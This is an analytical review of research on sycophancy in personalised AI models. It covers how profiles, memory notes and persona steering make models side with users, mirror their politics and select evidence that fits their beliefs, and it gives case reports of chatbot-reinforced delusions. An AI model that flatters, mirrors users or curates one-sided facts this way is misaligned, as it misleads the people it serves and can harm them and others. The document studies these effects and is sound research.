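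$$\text{frank: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70 \qquad \text{reassuring: } 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.62$$

The frank answer does better. If a profile makes it 80% likely that this user wants comfort, the rates become

$$\text{frank: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50 \qquad \text{reassuring: } 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74$$

The reassuring answer now does better, although the company's accounts haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't run this calculation for each reply, but training on approval pushes it toward the answers that would score well in it.

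Kelley and Riedl found some evidence that models give more hedged and open responses to users who seem to prefer validation. They had GPT-4o mini rate profiles of invented users from 1 to 5 on how much each user would prefer validating responses to direct ones. Other models then debated with these users. With each extra point, the odds that the profile had made a model's response more hedged and open rose by a factor of about 1.8.

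### Taking the user's side

Jain and colleagues distinguish two forms of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the model is overly agreeable or flattering, which protects the user's good opinion of themselves. In perspective sycophancy, the model presents an issue too much from the user's point of view, which it can do without openly endorsing that view.

To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where strangers judge who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in all ten. One traveller, for example, had spent a 17-hour layover in a free hotel while a friend without a visa had to stay in a noisy part of the airport with no seats. The researchers had ChatGPT shorten each story so that any student could plausibly have asked about it, and end it with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They classed a response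 as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

Five models answered without any context and then with three kinds of added text: a student's real conversations from the two-week study, a memory profile distilled from those conversations, and synthetic conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With synthetic conversations | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
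|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

The changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in about 75% of cases, up from 30%. Strictly, the 45-point estimate applies to students who were neither men nor liberals. Adding the regression's other terms gives increases of 37 to 48 points for the other groups, and the differences between groups were not significant.

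The memory profile came with an instruction to respond based on the user's personality traits, but the raw conversations did not. The instruction may therefore explain part of the rise, and Jain and colleagues suggest it could matter more than the information about the user. That would fit the small effect of raw conversations on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini.

The synthetic conversations made three models more agreeable, so some of the effect comes simply from having a long text in the prompt. The models may be continuing the pattern set by a long series of obliging replies. But the same conversations made GPT 5.1 less agreeable. Llama 4 Scout's results need particular caution. It produced gibberish with many of the long texts, so the researchers excluded 55% of its synthetic contexts and 38% of its real ones.

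Jain and colleagues asked students how well Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and found no significant relation between these ratings and how much the models agreed with the students. If profiles affected agreement purely by revealing what a student wanted to hear, more accurate descriptions should have gone with more agreement. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because most students found the descriptions at least somewhat accurate, which left few inaccurate ones for comparison.

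GPT-4o classified the responses as sycophantic or not. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300, while the annotators agreed with each other 75% of the time. The shortened stories are a bigger problem. In one, someone who gets home from work at 5:30 wants quiet, but a friend's guests usually stay until 7. Forum users blamed the person who wanted quiet, but they had read a longer story, and "you weren't wrong" is a reasonable reply to the short one. The starting rates may therefore overstate sycophancy. The changes in those rates are more informative, because a judgment on the same few sentences should rarely depend on a summary of the user's personality.

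### Mirroring political views

To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw one explanation written with their conversations as context and one written without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own political views.

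Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but it mattered when the model could infer the student's politics from them. When a model gave a description that the student rated "very accurate", its explanations were closer to the student's views than when it declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A similar test with personal advice found the effect for Claude but not for GPT 4.1 Mini.

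Some of this could reflect generous raters. A student who gives high marks to everything would rate both the model's description of their politics and its policy explanations highly, and the regression has no term to separate this habit from real mirroring. Comparing each student's two ratings directly reduces the problem, and the differences between them also tended to be more positive when the description was more accurate.

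A model can mirror a reader's politics without saying anything false. In one pair of explanations about election integrity, one proposed compulsory photo identification for voters and the other proposed paper ballots. Both are real options, but if a model always picks the one that suits the reader's politics, the reader learns less about the alternatives.

### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl tested nine models with 500 invented users. They drew each user's age, income, intelligence, Big Five traits and other attributes at random, and GPT-4o turned these into a self-description of 100 to 150 words. They then added one of these descriptions to a prompt without telling the model how to use it. Because the traits were random, an average change in the answers must come from having any user description at all, rather than from particular traits.

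GPT-4o mini compared each personalised response with a generic one. If personalisation had no effect, it would pick the personalised response 50% of the time.

| Task | GPT-4o mini was asked which response | Personalised response picked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Gives more emotional validation | 65.8% |
| | Hedges more | 70.0% |
| | Accepts the question's framing more | 26.8% |
| Moral judgment | Gives more emotional validation | 63.8% |
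| | Hedges more | 68.3% |
| | Accepts the question's framing more | 50.9% |
| | Holds the user more responsible | 50.3% |
| Debate | Is more open and less confident | 70.4% |

A user profile made responses warmer and softer in both advice and moral judgment. On average, it did not change the moral judgments themselves, but it made models giving advice much more likely to question how the user saw the problem. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes models more independent as advisers but less independent as debating partners. They think models have learned from training data that advisers use personal details to diagnose a problem, while peers use them to get along.

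The result for advice is good evidence for personalisation, because a sympathetic adviser who questions the user's assumptions is close to ideal. But questioning the user's framing doesn't guarantee a better answer. One of the questions was how to prevent buyer's remorse after a large purchase. A model given a neurotic user persona might turn to the user's anxiety, and GPT-4o mini would count this as challenging the framing, even though the user may only have wanted to know about return policies.

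The result was different for questions with known answers. When Kelley and Riedl had the user assert a wrong answer to law and philosophy questions, the models' accuracy fell by 14 to 15 percentage points on average. Adding a persona describing the user lowered it by only about one more point.

#### Problems with the debate results

Kelley and Riedl count hedging as affective when a model gives advice. In the one-reply debates, they count "openness" as epistemic, even though GPT-4o mini scored it largely by hedging words, questions and acknowledgments. A model could say "perhaps" more often and still defend the same position, so the debate score doesn't establish that models became less independent. Kelley and Riedl also don't report checking GPT-4o mini's verdicts against human judgments, so it is unclear how often people would agree.

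A longer test measured positions more directly. One copy of Qwen3 235B defended a view for ten rounds while another copy attacked it, and GPT-4o mini judged after each round whether the defender had switched sides. Giving the defender a persona of its opponent did not significantly increase switching unless the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, which made the odds of a switch about 2.4 times as high. On GoalPref-Bench, such arguments made the odds of abandoning the user's long-term goal about 4.6 times as high.

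Personal stories give a model arguments as well as information about the user. A nurse's account of working through a staff shortage is evidence about the shortage, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily flattering her. It would be more worrying if the model changed its answer because of a story irrelevant to the question, but the experiment doesn't separate the two cases.

The long test also used only Qwen3 235B, an unusually accommodating model that had the highest hedging scores of the nine in both advice and moral judgment. The contrast between advisers and peers is also uncertain because Kelley and Riedl class the long-term goal scenarios as conversations between peers, even though the prompt for those scenarios describes the model as designed to help a client. To show that the role makes the difference, they would need to give a model the same question in both roles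 and score both answers the same way.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used conflicts from the same Reddit forum in which the user was at fault. Jain and colleagues found that profiles made some models far more likely to clear the user of blame, whereas Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in blame. Their methods of scoring can't explain this difference. Suppose a profile makes a model clear the user in $\Delta$ percentage points more cases, and the judge splits all other pairs evenly. The personalised response should then assign more responsibility in

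$$50 - \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

percent of comparisons. A rise of 45 points, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give 27.5%. Kelley and Riedl's nine models ranged from 46.9% to 53.2%, which corresponds to shifts of about 6 points at most.

The instruction to use the user's traits is a more likely explanation, since only Jain and colleagues included it. Their users also asked "Was I wrong?", which invites reassurance, whereas Kelley and Riedl asked in neutral terms whether "the user" was justified. Length may matter too. Jain and colleagues limited responses to 75 words, while Kelley and Riedl allowed about 250, so a sympathetic opening could leave little room for criticism in the shorter responses. The studies also used different models, and a memory profile of a real student may affect a model differently from a random persona.

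The studies also differ on whether irrelevant text has an effect. Kelley and Riedl replaced the persona with 136 words about Washington, D.C., and found no effect on Qwen3 235B. Jain and colleagues' synthetic text averaged about 34,000 tokens, so it may take far more text to change a model's behaviour.

Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same models real and random profiles, each with and without the instruction. If the instruction were the cause, developers could still give a model information about its user, but they would have to take care in telling it how to use that information.

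### Irrelevant details and missing options

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for other side effects with a test called PRISK. They gave 13 models a user profile, excerpts from past conversations, both, or neither. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The past conversations were on related subjects but didn't contain the answer to the question.

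The table gives averages over the 13 models, calculated from the paper's results for each one. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Neither | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal references | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Includes useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The first row partly reflects how the test works, because a model without a profile has no personal details to mention. Comparing the models is more informative. With a profile, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11, so irrelevant references are avoidable. Some were merely silly, as when a retired police officer asked what gross domestic product measures and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it to crime statistics. Others were intrusive. A student who asked what a balance sheet shows got an answer that also mentioned her new baby,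 money worries and lack of sleep. Profiles also lowered accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions by up to 4.3%.

To measure missing options, Wang and colleagues asked for open-ended advice on behalf of 50 different users and collected every option that the models suggested. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user. The score is the share of useful options that the user was actually offered:

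$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{\text{useful options offered}}{\text{all useful options}}$$

For one user and question, there were 39 options, 16 of them useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered 19 options without a profile and 12 with one. Seven of those 12 were useful, so its recall with the profile was 7/16, or 44%.

A short list can be useful, because people often want an adviser to narrow their choices. Recall falls with every useful option left out, even if the list includes the best three. But in this case five of the 12 options were not on the useful list, so Gemini had narrowed the choice without selecting especially well. Wang and colleagues also found that the useful options it left out depended on attributes such as gender, age and physical health. That is harder to defend, since users can't ask about options they don't know exist.

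The sycophancy test combined cases where the user was clearly at fault with questions on which the model should have stayed neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance score fell from 55.1 without a profile to 0.9 with one. (The paper's text attributes these figures to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its results table lists them under Pro.) GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2 to 10.3, so the stability that Jain and colleagues found in GPT 5.1 doesn't hold for every later OpenAI model or every test.

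To find out which part of the profile was responsible, Wang and colleagues reversed the user's stated preference, for instance from option A to option B. The model's position also reversed in 94.8% of cases. In a separate analysis of questions that had drawn sycophantic answers, 57.8% of the questions drew them for at least three-quarters of the users tested. The two results would be consistent if the question largely determines whether a model answers sycophantically, and the user's preference determines which side it takes.

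The profile stated a preference, so the models could mirror it more easily than if they had to infer someone's politics from questions about coursework. This setup is still realistic, because users often tell assistants what they prefer. Six annotators checked a sample of the automatic judgments and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, depending on the measure.

### What a memory system keeps

In PRISK, past conversations had less effect than profiles, but they contained no mistaken beliefs about the question. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested past conversations that did. All four authors work for Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and they propose their own changes to memory systems, so they have some commercial interest in finding faults in existing ones.

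The researchers started with 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each, a language model invented a misconception or a personal principle that would lead someone to the wrong answer, and a simulated user expressed it in a short chat with an assistant. The researchers then asked a model the original question with no context, with the whole chat, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from the chat.

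Their measure covers only questions that the model gets right without context, and gives the share on which it switches to the user's wrong answer:

$$P(\text{user's wrong answer with context} \mid \text{right answer without context})$$

The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

| Context | Switches, science and medicine | Switches, moral dilemmas | Accuracy, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
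| Whole chat | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |

The first row shows how often the model changes its answer by chance when asked again. Memory notes had a small effect on science and medicine but a very large one on moral dilemmas, where Mem0 brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Mem0's notes for a dilemma averaged only 47 tokens, so a sentence or two was enough to have this effect. Other models showed the same pattern: Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole chat to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 69.8%.

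Bensal and colleagues think the main problem is what the systems leave out. A note may record a user's belief but omit the assistant's objection to it. The results support this. When the assistant in the chat argued against the user instead of supporting them, switching on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, presumably because its notes now recorded the user's new view. The wording that presents the notes to the model also contributed, but less than their content.

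Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the simulated user had been right, the notes changed the model's answer from wrong to right in 72% to 87% of moral dilemmas and about 40% of science questions. Using the whole chat instead also corrected 40% of the science answers. This would help a user who knows their own medical history better than the model does.

The moral results may overstate sycophancy. If the only note is "The user thinks loyalty to friends matters more than telling the truth", and the next question asks which of two actions is right, the model could reasonably infer that it should answer by the user's principles. That would be a success if the aim were imitation. A real memory also holds many unrelated notes, which might weaken the effect of any one. Human raters found most of the simulated chats at least partly realistic, though less realistic than real ones.

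These experiments suggest that content changes most when the stored information includes a position on the question. Models' answers moved toward political views they could infer, preferences in a profile and principles in a memory note. Random traits mostly changed how sympathetic and hesitant the answers were. Jain and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because personality summaries had a large effect on agreement, but the instruction to use the summaries may explain that. All of these models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

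### Traits set by steering or training

The experiments so far gave a model information about its user. Developers can also change the model's own character, and this too can affect more than tone. Kelley and Riedl cite a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title reports that training language models to be warm and empathetic "makes them less reliable and more sycophantic". That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to adapt only the affective side, because they would be adjusting warmth. But in Han and colleagues' experiment, prompting a model to be agreeable did not make it more sycophantic, so the result may depend on whether developers use training or a prompt.

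Kelley and Riedl also cite *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that traits such as agreeableness change how much biased or toxic content a model produces. If so, two users whose assistants are matched to different personalities could, without asking for it, get answers to the same question that are biased in different ways.

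Effects on reasoning vary with the method. In Li and colleagues' work, a prompt for high neuroticism halved Llama-3-70B's mathematics score, but steering with PAS had little effect. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues' model scored 73.47% without steering, and 74.15% and 72.75% after steering. Each change is about nine or ten answers, which could easily be chance. Steering may still have a real effect, since the model did slightly worse on all eight reasoning tests when steered toward low conscientiousness. But PAS barely changes the traits shown in written answers, which may be why it has so little effect on reasoning. A method that shifted personality more strongly could harm reasoning more.

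### Users high in Dark Triad traits

For most traits, a badly matched assistant mainly affects its user. But matching a user high in Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy can also harm the people around them. For example, a manager who scores high on Machiavellianism might ask an assistant to draft a message asking a colleague to take over a project that is about to fail. An assistant that imitates the manager would praise the colleague's talent and leave out the missed deadlines. It would fit the manager very well but harm the colleague, who never agreed to any of this.

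An assistant that aims to serve the user could instead use the same information to point out that the colleague will discover the deadlines within a week and that the manager will need the colleague's help again. This appeals to the manager's self-interest, so it takes the manager's personality into account without adopting it. The assistant could also offer a message that is honest about the project's problems and still makes a good case for taking it on.

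Tone is hard to separate from content when the user is narcissistic. A tone that matches someone who craves admiration is an admiring one, and constant admiration implies that their ideas are good. A developer who adapted only the model's tone could still end up confirming the user's inflated view of their own work.

Current methods may not closely match users with traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. PAS did poorly on both traits, while GPT-4o predicted people's questionnaire answers on them much better from its prompt. But a model may predict that someone would agree with a callous statement and still refuse to help them act on it.

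A system that inferred these traits from ordinary chats could also misjudge many users. If it were as inaccurate as GPT-4 was at inferring the Big Five from Facebook posts, only about one in seven of the users it placed in the top 5% for a trait would belong there. The other six would get an assistant fitted to callousness or vanity they don't have.

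## What matched answers do to people's views

Suppose the anxious employee is 60% sure that the new company is in financial trouble. They ask an assistant that they take to be right 80% of the time, and it agrees with them. An assistant with that accuracy would agree in 80% of cases where such a claim is true and in 20% of cases where it is false, so agreement is four times as likely if the company really is in trouble. Bayes' rule multiplies the employee's odds by that ratio:

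$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 6$$

Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6/7, so the employee should now be about 86% sure.

If the assistant only mirrors the employee, it agrees whether or not the company is in trouble, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the employee should still be 60% sure. The harm comes from treating that agreement as independent advice. An employee who asks three times in different words, and counts each answer as fresh evidence with a ratio of 4, reaches odds of $1.5 \times 4^3 = 96$, or 99% confidence, without having learned anything about the company.

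Most assistants probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one mirrors the user half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer that is 80% accurate. It agrees with 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so its agreement should raise the employee's confidence only from 60% to 69%. It disagrees only when it isn't mirroring, so an objection is as informative as an honest adviser's and should lower the employee's confidence from 60% to 27%. An assistant that objected to everything would be as uninformative as one that agreed with everything.

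### Evidence chosen to fit the user

Chatbots usually give reasons as well as verdicts, and reasons can mislead even when they are true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe sycophancy as a sampling problem. The user states a hypothesis $h^*$, and the assistant offers examples that would be typical if $h^*$ were true, instead of examples drawn from the world as it is. A user who doesn't know this updates on each example in the normal way. Averaged over many such users, the result is

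$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

where $d_0$ is what they knew before and $d_1$ is the assistant's example. As a group, they are no closer to the truth than before, but each of them becomes more certain. If 100 people are each 60% sure that the company is in trouble, and each voices one view or the other in proportion to that confidence, long conversations would leave about 60 of them nearly certain of trouble and 40 nearly certain that all is well.

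*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback over 100 rounds of conversation. In each round, the simulated user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. The user starts undecided, and the paper calls a spiral "catastrophic" if the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim. That takes at least 12 more pieces of evidence for the claim than against it, since each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5.

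In the simulations, an impartial chatbot almost never produced a catastrophic spiral. A chatbot that always flattered the user, and invented evidence when necessary, produced one in half of them. Even one that did so in only a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinions.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem. The arithmetic shows why. If a user states the false claim, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and a flattering chatbot will report that piece. If the user states the true claim, the chatbot reports evidence for the false one only when both pieces point that way, which has a chance of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A user who believes the false claim with probability $q$ will therefore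 receive support for it with probability

$$0.64q + 0.16(1 - q)$$

This exceeds one half when $q$ is above about 0.71. Below that level, the chatbot's facts still tend to move the user back toward the truth, but above it they tend to move the user further away, even though all of them are accurate. The risk is to users who start with a strong false belief or reach one through bad luck.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them and tried to estimate how often it did. These users spiralled much less, and they could detect a chatbot that flattered them in most of its replies. But moderate flattery still raised the rate of spirals, and a chatbot that flattered these users with selected facts caused more spirals than one that made things up, because the selection was harder to detect.

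People differ from these simulated users in ways that could make them safer or more vulnerable. They talk to friends, read the news and get bored of a subject, but they also count the same argument twice when it is reworded. The simulations show that flattery alone can produce a spiral, but not how often it does so in practice.

#### A guessing game with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on people with a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind it, stating a guess and their confidence each time. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people's guesses in tasks like this are too narrow, such as "each number increases by 2". After each guess, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed another sequence that fitted the true rule.

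| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Adding praise did not lower the success rate, so the problem was apparently the chatbot's choice of examples rather than its tone.

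Contradiction did not clearly help either, since its lead over confirmation could easily be due to chance. The reason may be that contradicting one wrong guess can lead people to another. In the researchers' example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but can lead people to guess "increases by equal steps", which is equally wrong. Random sequences worked best because they didn't depend on the person's guess. However, a number puzzle has no emotional stakes, and people rarely see a random sample of evidence about their own lives.

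### Being told you were right

The strongest evidence on conduct comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which the forum had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

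| Experiment | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The figures are points on a seven-point scale and compare people who got the affirming reply with people who got the disapproving one. Willingness to repair combines apologising, improving the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the affirming one.

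Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies, because they found that people often took those as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. This matters most in the live chat. According to an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous real conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had blamed the poster, but participants had nothing at stake in them.

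A friendly, informal tone made no significant difference to people's judgments of the conflict. A verdict in their favour convinced people that they were right whatever its tone, but warmth alone did not, which supports separating affective from epistemic alignment. Telling participants that a person had written the reply also made no significant difference to their judgments, although they trusted the supposed human more. The favourable verdict had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, and many participants described the affirming chatbot as fair or honest.

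A single conversation can't show what happens to someone who consults such a chatbot every week. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,075 people in total, one of which followed a representative American sample for three weeks. Sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. This is a plausible result of getting used to a companion that always takes your side, and it would also deprive users of friends who might correct them.

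### Political opinions and echo chambers

An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly encounter views like their own, which makes those views seem better supported than they are. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single chatbot can have this effect. Across three experiments, 3,285 people discussed topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots, some of which validated their views and some of which challenged them.

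Chatbots that validated people's political views made those views slightly more extreme. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validation raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points, while a chatbot that challenged the user lowered extremity by 2.28 points. A chatbot based on GPT-4 without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would. An ordinary assistant therefore does not necessarily make people's political views more extreme, at least in one short conversation.

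These shifts are much smaller than those in the experiments on personal conflicts. The rise of 1.04 points in the live chat is about 17% of the seven-point scale's range. People have usually heard the arguments about gun control many times, but they may have only their own memory of a quarrel with a friend. Cheng and colleagues also chose conflicts on which opinions could change.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of validation and information. A chatbot that validated the user produced more extreme attitudes than one that disagreed, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation without facts mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This matches the result of the guessing game, and it suggests that an assistant could do most of the harm in a neutral voice, by presenting accurate facts from one side.

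People also thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, which hides the problem. In terms of the worked example, they gave full weight to agreement that might be mirroring and discounted the objections they should have taken most seriously. Sun and Wang (2025) found a related pattern among 224 people. A chatbot that adopted users' positions seemed less authentic and less trustworthy when it also complimented them, but gained trust when its tone was neutral.

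Users contribute to the echo chamber through their questions. Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines in which people looking for information about caffeine typed queries such as "caffeine health risks", which return mostly risks. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared conventional search with a conversational system built on a language model. People asked the conversational system more one-sided questions, and a version that expressed their own opinion made the bias worse. The study measured what people looked for, which comes before any change in their beliefs.

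Chatbots can also weaken the views people already hold. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked to chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views, and their positions on those issues became less polarised. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* describes experiments in which more than 3,000 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their belief weakened, although most still believed the theory afterwards.

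The conspiracy experiments are good evidence for one kind of personalisation. The chatbot answered the theory the participant had described, which a general fact sheet can't do. An assistant that knew why the employee thinks the new company is in trouble could likewise check the particular rumour or balance sheet that worries them. To do this, it needs to know the employee's reasons, but it doesn't have to share their personality or conclusion.

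### What these experiments say about matching

Nearly all of this research tests agreement and not personality matching.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they match personality? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the reply affirmed or condemned the user's conduct | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | Whether the chatbot validated or challenged the user's politics | No |
| Batista and Griffiths | How the chatbot chose its examples | No |
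| Sharma and colleagues | The kind of search system and its opinion | No |
| Eder and colleagues | The chatbot's opinion and, separately, its extraversion | Yes, on one trait |

The experiment by Eder and colleagues is the closest to a direct test, and in it a shared opinion mattered more than shared extraversion. Cheng and colleagues gave participants a short Big Five questionnaire only to check whether some people were more easily affected than others, and found no trait that significantly changed the effect. Agreement seems to affect most people even when it isn't tailored to their personality.

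The case that matching reinforces beliefs therefore has to go through two steps. Giving a model information about its user sometimes makes it agree more, as Jain and colleagues found, and agreement makes users more convinced. Multiplying the steps gives a rough idea of the size. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in 45 percentage points more cases. If each of those changes from criticism to approval raised the user's sense of being right by the 1.04 points measured in the live chat, the average rise would be

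$$0.45 \times 1.04 \approx 0.47$$

points on the seven-point scale. For GPT 5.1, whose agreement rose by only 3 points, the figure would be 0.03. The calculation joins two studies with different users, questions and models, so it could be well off. But it suggests that the effect depends far more on how a particular model uses a profile than on personalisation as such.

Matching could also change how much a user trusts an assistant, even if it agrees with them no more often than any other. They might trust it more because it sounds like them, or less because they find it tiresome to hear their own worries repeated. Calacci, a researcher who worked with Jain, notes in a Penn State announcement that nobody yet knows the benefits or risks of long-term interaction with AI models that resemble their users. A direct test would give people assistants with matched or randomly chosen personalities,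 hold the assistants' positions and evidence fixed, and measure the users' beliefs after several months.

### Reports of delusions

Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and support groups have described people who became convinced of bizarre ideas during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who had been using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. When Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300, and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

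Agreement is the most commonly suggested cause, but "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on possible mechanisms, distinguishes between validating a belief, elaborating on it, responding with great enthusiasm, and mirroring the user's emotions. Elaboration may be the most dangerous of these, because a chatbot that adds a history, a vocabulary and a next step to a suspicion turns it into a system of belief, while one that only says "you may be right" leaves it as it was.

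The paper also suggests that feeling understood can lead users to accept what a chatbot tells them, whatever the content. If so, adapting a chatbot's tone might not be safe even when the content stays the same. The experiments with imagined conflicts found no such effect of warmth on people's judgments, but their participants read only one reply. Months of conversation with a chatbot that shares a user's phrasing and moods could have a different effect.

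Personalised content can also reinforce a user's beliefs across conversations. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a feedback loop that runs through the conversation history and stored memory. (*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.) A user's paranoid remark becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the model's reply encourages a stronger remark. Memory can then carry the theme into the next chat, in which case starting a new conversation doesn't give the user a fresh opinion. This is more worrying because, as noted earlier, some memory systems keep a user's belief but drop the assistant's objection.

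To illustrate the loop, the researchers had a language model play a user whose colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and who suspected they had been left out on purpose. Another language model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10, and in the pairing the researchers present in detail, ratings rose over ten conversations. The simulation shows that two models can escalate together, but it provides little evidence about how a person would react, since a person could ask a colleague about the lunch.

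Case reports involve real people but have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot for hours because of the illness, and drugs or lack of sleep may contribute to both the psychosis and the long conversations. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research in which users kept talking for longer when a chatbot endorsed their delusions or gave them grand significance. Endorsement may keep people talking, but people with stronger delusions may also talk for longer and draw out more endorsement.

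Case reports can't supply a rate either. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users (an invented figure) developed a delusion each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 120,000 people, many of whom would discuss it with the chatbot. A few hundred documented cases could be a small part of those unrelated cases or of a large new problem, because most cases of either kind would never reach a journalist or a support group.

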